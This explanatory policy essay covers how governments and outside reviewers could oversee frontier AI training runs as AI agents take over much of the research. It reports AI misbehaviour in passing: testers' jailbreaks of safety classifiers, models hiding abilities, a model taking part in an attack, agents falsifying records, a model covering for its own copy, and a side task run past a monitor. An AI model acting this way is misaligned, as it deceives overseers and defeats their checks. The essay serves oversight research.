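Access helps outsiders judge more accurately only if they can interpret what they see. Harshvardhan Pandit, an AI researcher quoted by ZDFheute, thinks the responsible unit at the AI Office needs many more people and much more technical expertise. Experts are hard to recruit on government pay. In 2024 Haven put leading researchers' private-sector salaries at close to $1 million, far above what a government agency usually offers, and competition between AI companies has probably not narrowed the gap since.

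The Commission has tried to make up for this with advisers. Its scientific panel includes Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office briefed its advisory forum in November on recent incidents and the automation of AI research. Advisers can help the office ask good questions, but it would also need full-time staff to go through the logs, since three specialists who spent six days at OpenAI barely had time to answer one narrow question.

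The UK AI Security Institute shows what a government can learn once it has hired such people. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. The American testers found that o1 solved 45% of a set of hacking exercises, compared with 35% for the best earlier model they tried. Anthropic and OpenAI later gave both institutes non-public versions of their classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Government testers evaded the filters with encoded messages and found universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a safeguard on almost any subject. The companies used these findings to strengthen the safeguards, according to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues. Staff at the British institute also ran most of the experiment in which models concealed their abilities.

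This is good evidence that officials can match a developer's staff at finding faults in an existing model or safeguard. It is weaker evidence that they could judge a plan for a model that does not exist yet. The British institute also has no legal power to demand access, so a company that disliked its findings could stop cooperating.

### Borrowing staff from the developers

A government could acquire expertise faster through secondment, in which one organization temporarily lends an employee to another. An engineer on loan from Anthropic would understand a safety case at once, but would expect to return to the company and might own shares in it. American criminal law bars federal officials from working on matters in which they or their employer have a financial interest, so the engineer normally couldn't review Anthropic's case. They could review OpenAI's instead, but OpenAI would then be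 showing its methods to a competitor's employee.

Secondees are therefore more useful for teaching than for deciding whether to approve runs. They could write tests or show officials how to read training logs. Former employees who have sold their shares are a safer choice for those decisions. Several senior researchers at the British institute came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a cooling-off period for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction. A long period would have a drawback, because experience of frontier training goes out of date quickly.

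A government could also post its own officials to a developer. They would keep their public salaries and learn some of what the staff know but never write down. An official who spent a year there would face the same pull towards the company's point of view as a resident inspector at a power plant.

The Commission's rules for independent experts show how hard it is to find experts who are both knowledgeable and independent. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contract the expert has had with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have agreements with developers, so the rule counts against the organisations with the most relevant experience. It does not exclude them outright, but a developer may object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if the developer clearly shows that the expert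 does not qualify.

### Cleared reviewers

A cleared reviewer is an outside expert whom an authority has vetted to see secret or commercially sensitive material under binding rules. Only governments can clear people to see classified information, but most of what a reviewer of a training run needs, such as training methods and unpublished test results, is not classified. It belongs to the company, which decides who may see it unless a law requires otherwise. A security clearance is evidence that a person can keep secrets, but it does not oblige a company such as OpenAI to give them access.

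The EU avoids this problem by attaching the vetting to a legal right of access. The Commission checks the security arrangements of its outside experts, who must keep developers' trade secrets confidential. The EU regulation's rules for disputes are also a promising model for reviewers of training runs. When the Commission accuses a developer of breaking the rules, the Commission's file may include other companies' secrets. A few named outside advisers to the developer can read the unredacted file, sometimes only on the Commission's premises, but may not share its contents with the developer. Any adviser who takes a job with the developer or a competitor within three years must tell the Commission.

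Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of an audit team, on the developer's site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also propose having AI systems summarise material too sensitive to share directly. That idea needs caution, since the AI agents METR's investigators used to read transcripts proved unreliable.

Some tests require classified knowledge. A company's staff cannot know which of a model's answers would help somebody build a nuclear weapon, and weapons scientists are not allowed to tell them everything they know. The US National Nuclear Security Administration began testing Anthropic's Claude models in a classified setting in 2024. It later gave the company a list of warning signs that uncleared staff could read, and Anthropic used the list to build a filter. On this question, a review by the company alone would have been less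 informed.

### What secrecy costs the public

Confidential review makes it hard for anyone else to tell whether the reviewers did their job. The Commission has not named the companies it questioned in August. California exempts developers' risk summaries and incident reports from its public records law. From 2027 the state will publish anonymised totals, which might show that incidents had doubled but not at which company. If a developer went ahead with a run against a cleared reviewer's advice, the reviewer might be unable to tell anyone.

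Companies can protect sensitive details and still share information with regulators and the public. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues recommend giving the public high-level summaries and sending sensitive details to regulators through secure channels. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors give boards, and in some cases regulators, the complete report. They also want a non-profit body, working to government-approved standards, to audit the auditors. Without revealing training methods, a reviewer could also publish whether they had supported a run, what they had been unable to see, and whether the company followed their advice. JASON, the group of cleared scientists who advise on nuclear weapons, has long published conclusions whose supporting evidence stays classified.

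Announcing a run in advance is harder, because the run's existence is itself a commercial secret. Competitors could learn of a new model long before its release and might speed up their own work in response. The regulator could receive the notice immediately and publish it some months later.

### More people, more leaks

Developers object that each additional person with access might leak. If 1,000 employees know the details of a run and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 63%. Adding ten equally careful outside reviewers raises it to about 64%, or to about 67% if each reviewer is ten times as likely to leak as an employee. These figures are invented, but they show that a few outsiders add little risk of a leak when many people already know the secret.

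The objection is stronger for model weights, which fewer people can reach and which a thief can use directly. Kwon and Casper expect foreign governments to target the models that companies keep for themselves. An agency that held copies from several developers would be a bigger target for spies than any one developer, and a single break-in could expose all the copies. Testers can avoid this risk by using de facto white-box access on the developer's own machines.

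That arrangement fits poorly with the Commission's power to have a developer switch off its logging. A developer could use the log to learn which tests to prepare for, but also to find out that somebody had copied the weights. If the Commission used this power, it would have to keep its own record of what its testers opened and protect it from both the developer and thieves.

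## How the knowledge gap changes when AI systems do the research

The case for insiders rests on what staff know about their own models. They learn much of it by doing the work, and AI agents now do a large part of that work at Anthropic and OpenAI.

When AI systems do the research, insiders and outsiders can both be ignorant of the same problem, a possibility the economic models left out. Suppose an engineer asks ten agents to build tasks for a reinforcement learning run and checks a sample of the results. An outsider may not know that the tasks exist. The engineer knows what they are for, but if an unchecked task has a faulty grader that rewards cheating, neither of them knows it. Giving the outsider the engineer's files would close the gap between them, but the faulty grader would still go unnoticed until somebody looked for it.

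In the earlier formula, staff's lead over outsiders is v − w. When AI agents do work that nobody has read, both v and w rise, so the lead can stay the same while everyone's judgment gets worse.

### How much of the research AI does

The simplest measure of AI's role in research is the share of code it writes. In its June 2026 paper *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is the company's own count, and it is a poor guide to who made the decisions. Claude could write all the code for an engineer who specifies it in detail and checks every line, or for one who approves it without reading it.

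Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, introduced in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, comes closer to measuring who directs the work. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works alone. At AL3, AI does large chunks of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it does most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that by August Claude worked at AL4 in 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, and at AL3 or above in more than 90%. It had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

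Anthropic built the index by sampling about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents and grouping them into 542 categories of varying detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then studied how people carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude grader assigned the levels.

The obvious weakness of this measure is that Claude rates Claude's work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledged this risk and the lack of any standard method. The grader could overstate Claude's role by accepting an agent's confident summary as proof that it had finished the job, or understate it by mistaking a person's routine comments for close direction. The jump from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how sudden the change was,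 because a task adds nothing to the AL4 figure until it crosses the line between levels. If the line lay at 75% of a task, a rise in Claude's share from 70% to 80% would take that task from not counting at all to counting in full.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had built an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it can have. Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*, a Ukrainian news report, says that in the six months before the announcement, agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

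A follow-up of 18 November, also titled *Research acceleration*, estimated how often OpenAI's agents finished a task on their own. Between March and October the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that part of the rise could come from researchers choosing better which tasks to hand over. The October rates varied widely by type of work. The table's October rates for technical questions and environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT.

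| Type of work | Tasks that agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Reinforcement learning environments matter most for approval. They supply the tasks, tools and grader a model learns from, and a mistake in one can teach the model to cheat. Agents working alone fail at building environments about seven times in ten, so it matters a great deal whether people catch the failures.

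METR's assessment of Anthropic instead estimated how much faster the company's models were improving. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, Anthropic would therefore be moving at about 1.2 without AI's help. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Most of the benchmark tasks have clear answers, so the results may overstate progress on messier work, and Infobae adds that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

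All of these figures measure how much work AI does or how fast models improve. There is less direct evidence on how well people understand the work that AI does for them.

### If outsiders fall further behind

The important knowledge may come to sit in internal systems that change every few weeks, with outsiders knowing less about them each month. Recent events give this some support. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express. In informal polls, staff reported twice the productivity gain from the newest internal model that they had reported from Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The internal models made it untenable to argue that Anthropic's pace had not changed apart from one jump with Mythos, though Mowshowitz notes that anyone who looked only at public models could argue this.

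Anthropic's official publications did not close the gap either. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared the public version of the company's August risk report with a private version and other unpublished data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". A reader of the public report would therefore have underestimated how fast the successor runs were coming. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, but it isn't obvious whether that gave it a reason to understate or overstate its progress, since rapid progress may attract investors as well as regulators.

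Outsiders also have far less computing power. The three investigators of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. By October, OpenAI put its median researcher's daily use of agents at $2,400 in list prices, and the 90th percentile at $23,000. At the higher rate, one researcher would use as much as all three investigators did in about 17 days.

The evidence against this possibility is that METR largely caught up with Anthropic's staff within eleven weeks. It held about 15 interviews and met frequently with the two employees it considered best informed about measuring acceleration, though Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. Staff therefore knew more about this question mostly because they had more access to information, which a company can choose to share. The gap remains wide for everyone without that access, because Anthropic redacted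 much of the evidence in METR's report of about 100 pages.

### If staff lose touch with the work

Staff could also lose their advantage because they no longer follow the work themselves, which its scale alone makes plausible. Raj reports that in August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time. The company's monitoring after the fact flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, roughly one or two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. Human reviewers see about 50 of the flagged transcripts, or about one in a million of the total, though people also read some of what their own agents produce.

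OpenAI's researchers face a smaller version of the same problem. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), agents did 5.7 workdays of effort per researcher per day in October, 11 times the level in May, counting eight hours of continuous work as one workday. That is almost 46 hours of activity, so a researcher would need most of a week to watch one day's output in real time.

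Human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company described this as an example of Amdahl's law, the rule that when one part of a process speeds up, the slowest remaining part limits the total gain. Suppose a project takes 80 hours of writing code and 20 hours of review. If AI writes the code ten times faster, the total falls from 100 hours to 28, of which 20 are review. Even instant writing would then save only 8 more hours, while halving the review would save 10. A team in a race therefore has a strong reason to review less, and productivity figures will not show the resulting loss in understanding.

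Staff may also lose the chance to gain tacit knowledge, because people pick it up from dull work such as watching runs and fixing faults. OpenAI's agents are best at monitoring training runs, and Help Net Security reports that they have also taken over some of the troubleshooting that internal support teams used to do. Experienced staff will remember what they learned before the agents arrived, but new recruits may never learn it.

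OpenAI asked 101 people in its research division what they would hypothetically give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, on a separate question, 30% of its computing power. A company that actually made that headcount cut would lose 40% of the people who might notice a problem.

There is good evidence that staff have not yet lost touch with the research. Researchers who worked on GPT-6 Astra credited people with all of its core ideas and said models helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, the pre-training researchers said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One credited it with key insights, and another said his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers in charge of post-training and safety monitoring still attributed every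 idea they named to people. Several also thought that agents lacked judgment about which research is worth doing, and that their output needed close checking before anyone scaled it up. Staff were describing their own importance, so they probably overstated it. Anthropic staff also told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

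OpenAI stresses that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". That may remain true even as their own judgment matters much less to the decision. A manager who approves a run based on analysis that only agents have examined in detail has what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, the right to decide, but the agents' analysis determines the outcome. The manager would be in the same position as an outside overseer today.

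If w rises in this way and v doesn't, the formula favours the outsider even if the staff's bias stays the same. But it is more likely that both rise, because outsiders get much of their understanding from the staff. If neither the staff nor the outsiders can tell safe runs from dangerous ones, both face the choice described earlier between approving all runs and refusing them all, and it matters much less which of them holds the veto.

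### If outsiders use AI to read the logs

Automation could also help outsiders catch up. Human researchers leave much of what they know unrecorded. Agents work by producing text, so their commands, messages and written reasoning can all be logged. An outsider with the complete log and enough AI analysts might learn more about a run than its own staff did.

The Hugging Face inquiry is the closest thing to a test, and its AI analysts were fast but unreliable. In both that inquiry and Anthropic's audit of planted saboteurs, AI was more useful for finding passages that a person should read than for interpreting the collection as a whole.

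AI analysts may be better at repeating work than at describing it. Anthropic's June paper cites a benchmark in which an AI is given the material behind a published study, reruns the work and checks whether the results hold. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had reached the top of the benchmark fifteen months later. A reviewer could have an agent rerun the safety tests an approval depends on, much as engineers repeated the Gujarat auditors' readings. A rerun can show that a test gives the score the developer reported, but not that the developer chose the right test.

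A reviewer's AI may also be weaker than the systems it is checking. In a progress report, METR (2026) describes an experiment in which one model pursued a side task while doing software tasks, and another model tried to detect the side task. The detection rate depended on the two models' relative strength. An outside reviewer limited to public models would presumably do worse against a developer's newest unreleased model. The remedy is to let the reviewer use that model on the developer's machines, but this brings back the dependence on the developer that outside review was meant to avoid.

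When AI systems also review the research, the reviewer and the reviewed work may rely on the same model. Suppose an AI check misses one fault in ten. If a second check with the same miss rate makes its mistakes independently, the two together miss only one in a hundred. If the second check uses the same model and misses exactly the same faults, they still miss one in ten. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, they miss 5.5%, more than five times the independent rate. Readers of a review with two AI checks cannot tell which figure applies unless someone has measured how often both checks miss the same fault.

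Shared mistakes could be unintentional, as when two copies of a model both overlook a badly written grader because it resembles graders they saw in training. They could also be deliberate, if a misaligned model recognised another copy of itself and covered for it. METR's inquiry ran this risk because GPT-5.6 Sol helped investigate the attack it had taken part in.

Using another company's model would reduce the overlap but not eliminate it, because developers train on much of the same public text. It would also require sending one developer's training records to a model that a competitor operates. Running an open-weight model on the developer's own computers would avoid that, but the model would be a weaker reviewer. Whichever model they use, reviewers could plant faults in the logs and count how many each AI analyst finds and how often two analysts miss the same one. They could then measure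 the correlation instead of guessing it, at least for the kinds of fault they think to plant.

Even a complete log is hard to get. OpenAI's first set of transcripts had gaps, and its agents falsified records. An agent that can edit its log can mislead every later reader, human or AI.

### Review in a faster research cycle

The three models that Anthropic finished between July and October came about five weeks apart. METR's assessment took eleven weeks. At that speed, one team reviewing every run would complete fewer than five reviews a year while the company finished about ten models. Three teams working in parallel could keep up. If the company's cycle halved again, keeping up would take five. METR was studying a whole research programme, so reviewing a single run should take less time, but with any fixed review length, the number of teams needed would still grow as the cycle shortened.

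AI can speed up a reviewer's reading, but it does much less to shorten interviews, arguments about redactions, or the time board members need to understand a finding. Amdahl's law therefore limits reviewers too. The time available may also shrink further. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's automation figures, in which Claude leads the company's internal research by mid-2027 and the research is close to fully automated by the end of that year. The extrapolation rests on a few months of data that Claude itself rated, so its dates deserve little weight. Ajeya Cotra of METR compared the November report with Anthropic's policy and thought that Anthropic had already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

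METR had warned of this kind of problem in May, in its review of Anthropic's February report. It objected that the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. A policy that takes effect only at full automation would let through several generations of models developed at that faster pace.

Faults found late take more work to deal with when models help to build their successors. If a reviewer discovers in November that a model trained in July had a hidden fault, the developer must also check what that model wrote, graded or changed in later runs. Charnock and colleagues list poisoned training data among the ways a misaligned internal model could affect its successor. Reviewing each run separately would miss a fault passed down this way, since each successor might look acceptable next to its predecessor.

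Reviewers could approve the conditions for training in advance and examine individual runs only when those conditions aren't met. A developer might train freely as long as a human expert reviews an agreed share of changes to the training process, monitors cover every workload, and new models score close to the staff's forecasts. A new training method or a score far above forecast would require a review before the next run. This is Aghion and Tirole's contingent delegation with the triggers written down beforehand, and it has the same flaw, because reviewers will tolerate moderate problems to avoid a disruptive stop. It also fails if only the developer measures the triggers.

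The timing of reports matters for the same reason. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers publish benchmark scores for internal models at each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. If reports were due only every 90 days, Anthropic could have reported its summer and autumn models together, after the earliest had already helped to build the latest.

### Records to keep now

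Reviewers cannot reconstruct a run if nobody kept records of it. Because OpenAI had deactivated the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, the investigators could not test whether it would repeat the attack or examine its internals for the cause.

The disclosures that Charnock and colleagues recommend would create a record against which outsiders could check later claims, but they describe a developer's practices in general. An outsider who wanted to reconstruct one particular run would need more detail:

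| Record | What an outsider could establish with it |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints from fixed points in the run | How the model behaved at each stage, using tests that may not exist yet |
| Training data, tasks and graders, in the exact versions used | Whether training rewarded cheating or concealment |
| Agents' full transcripts, with the version of the model behind each agent | What the agents did, and which earlier models shaped the run |
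| Every change to the code, with its author (person or model) and its reviewer | Which parts of the run no person had read |
| Alerts, and the times when each monitor was switched off | Whether the monitors could have caught a problem |
| Forecasts, safety case, objections and the names of those who decided | What staff believed before they knew the outcome |
| Abandoned and failed runs | Whether the successful run was typical |

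The cost of storing the transcripts looks modest. If Anthropic's agents produce 100 million transcripts a week and each averages 100,000 tokens, or about 400 kilobytes, a year's worth is roughly 2,000 terabytes. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing it would cost about $500,000 a year. The average length and the price are assumptions, but even ten times that amount would be small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Each checkpoint takes up far more space than a transcript, but a developer needs to keep only a few from each run.

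Outsiders need some assurance that the developer has not changed the records since making them. The developer could compute a cryptographic hash of each day's logs, a short string that would come out differently if anyone altered a single character, and deposit it with a regulator without revealing the logs' contents. Years later, a reviewer could compute the hash again and compare it with the deposited one to see whether the logs had changed. A hash cannot show that the logs were complete when the developer made them, so reviewers would also need a random test like the one that exposed the missing Hugging Face transcripts.

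The logs would also create risks, because they would contain trade secrets and details of how safeguards work. Charnock and colleagues warn that such details could help misaligned models evade the safeguards. Developers should therefore store the logs where agents can neither read nor edit them, and keep them out of later training data.

Companies also have a reason to keep fewer records than they could. A full record of objections and switched-off monitors would be valuable to a state attorney general, as OpenAI's dispute with California shows, and a company that deletes its logs after a month can avoid handing over damaging evidence. A legal duty to keep logs for several years would remove that advantage and apply equally to careful and careless developers. The duty would be most useful if it started early, because an outsider asked in 2028 to explain a fault in a new model may have to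 trace it back through systems that agents are building now.
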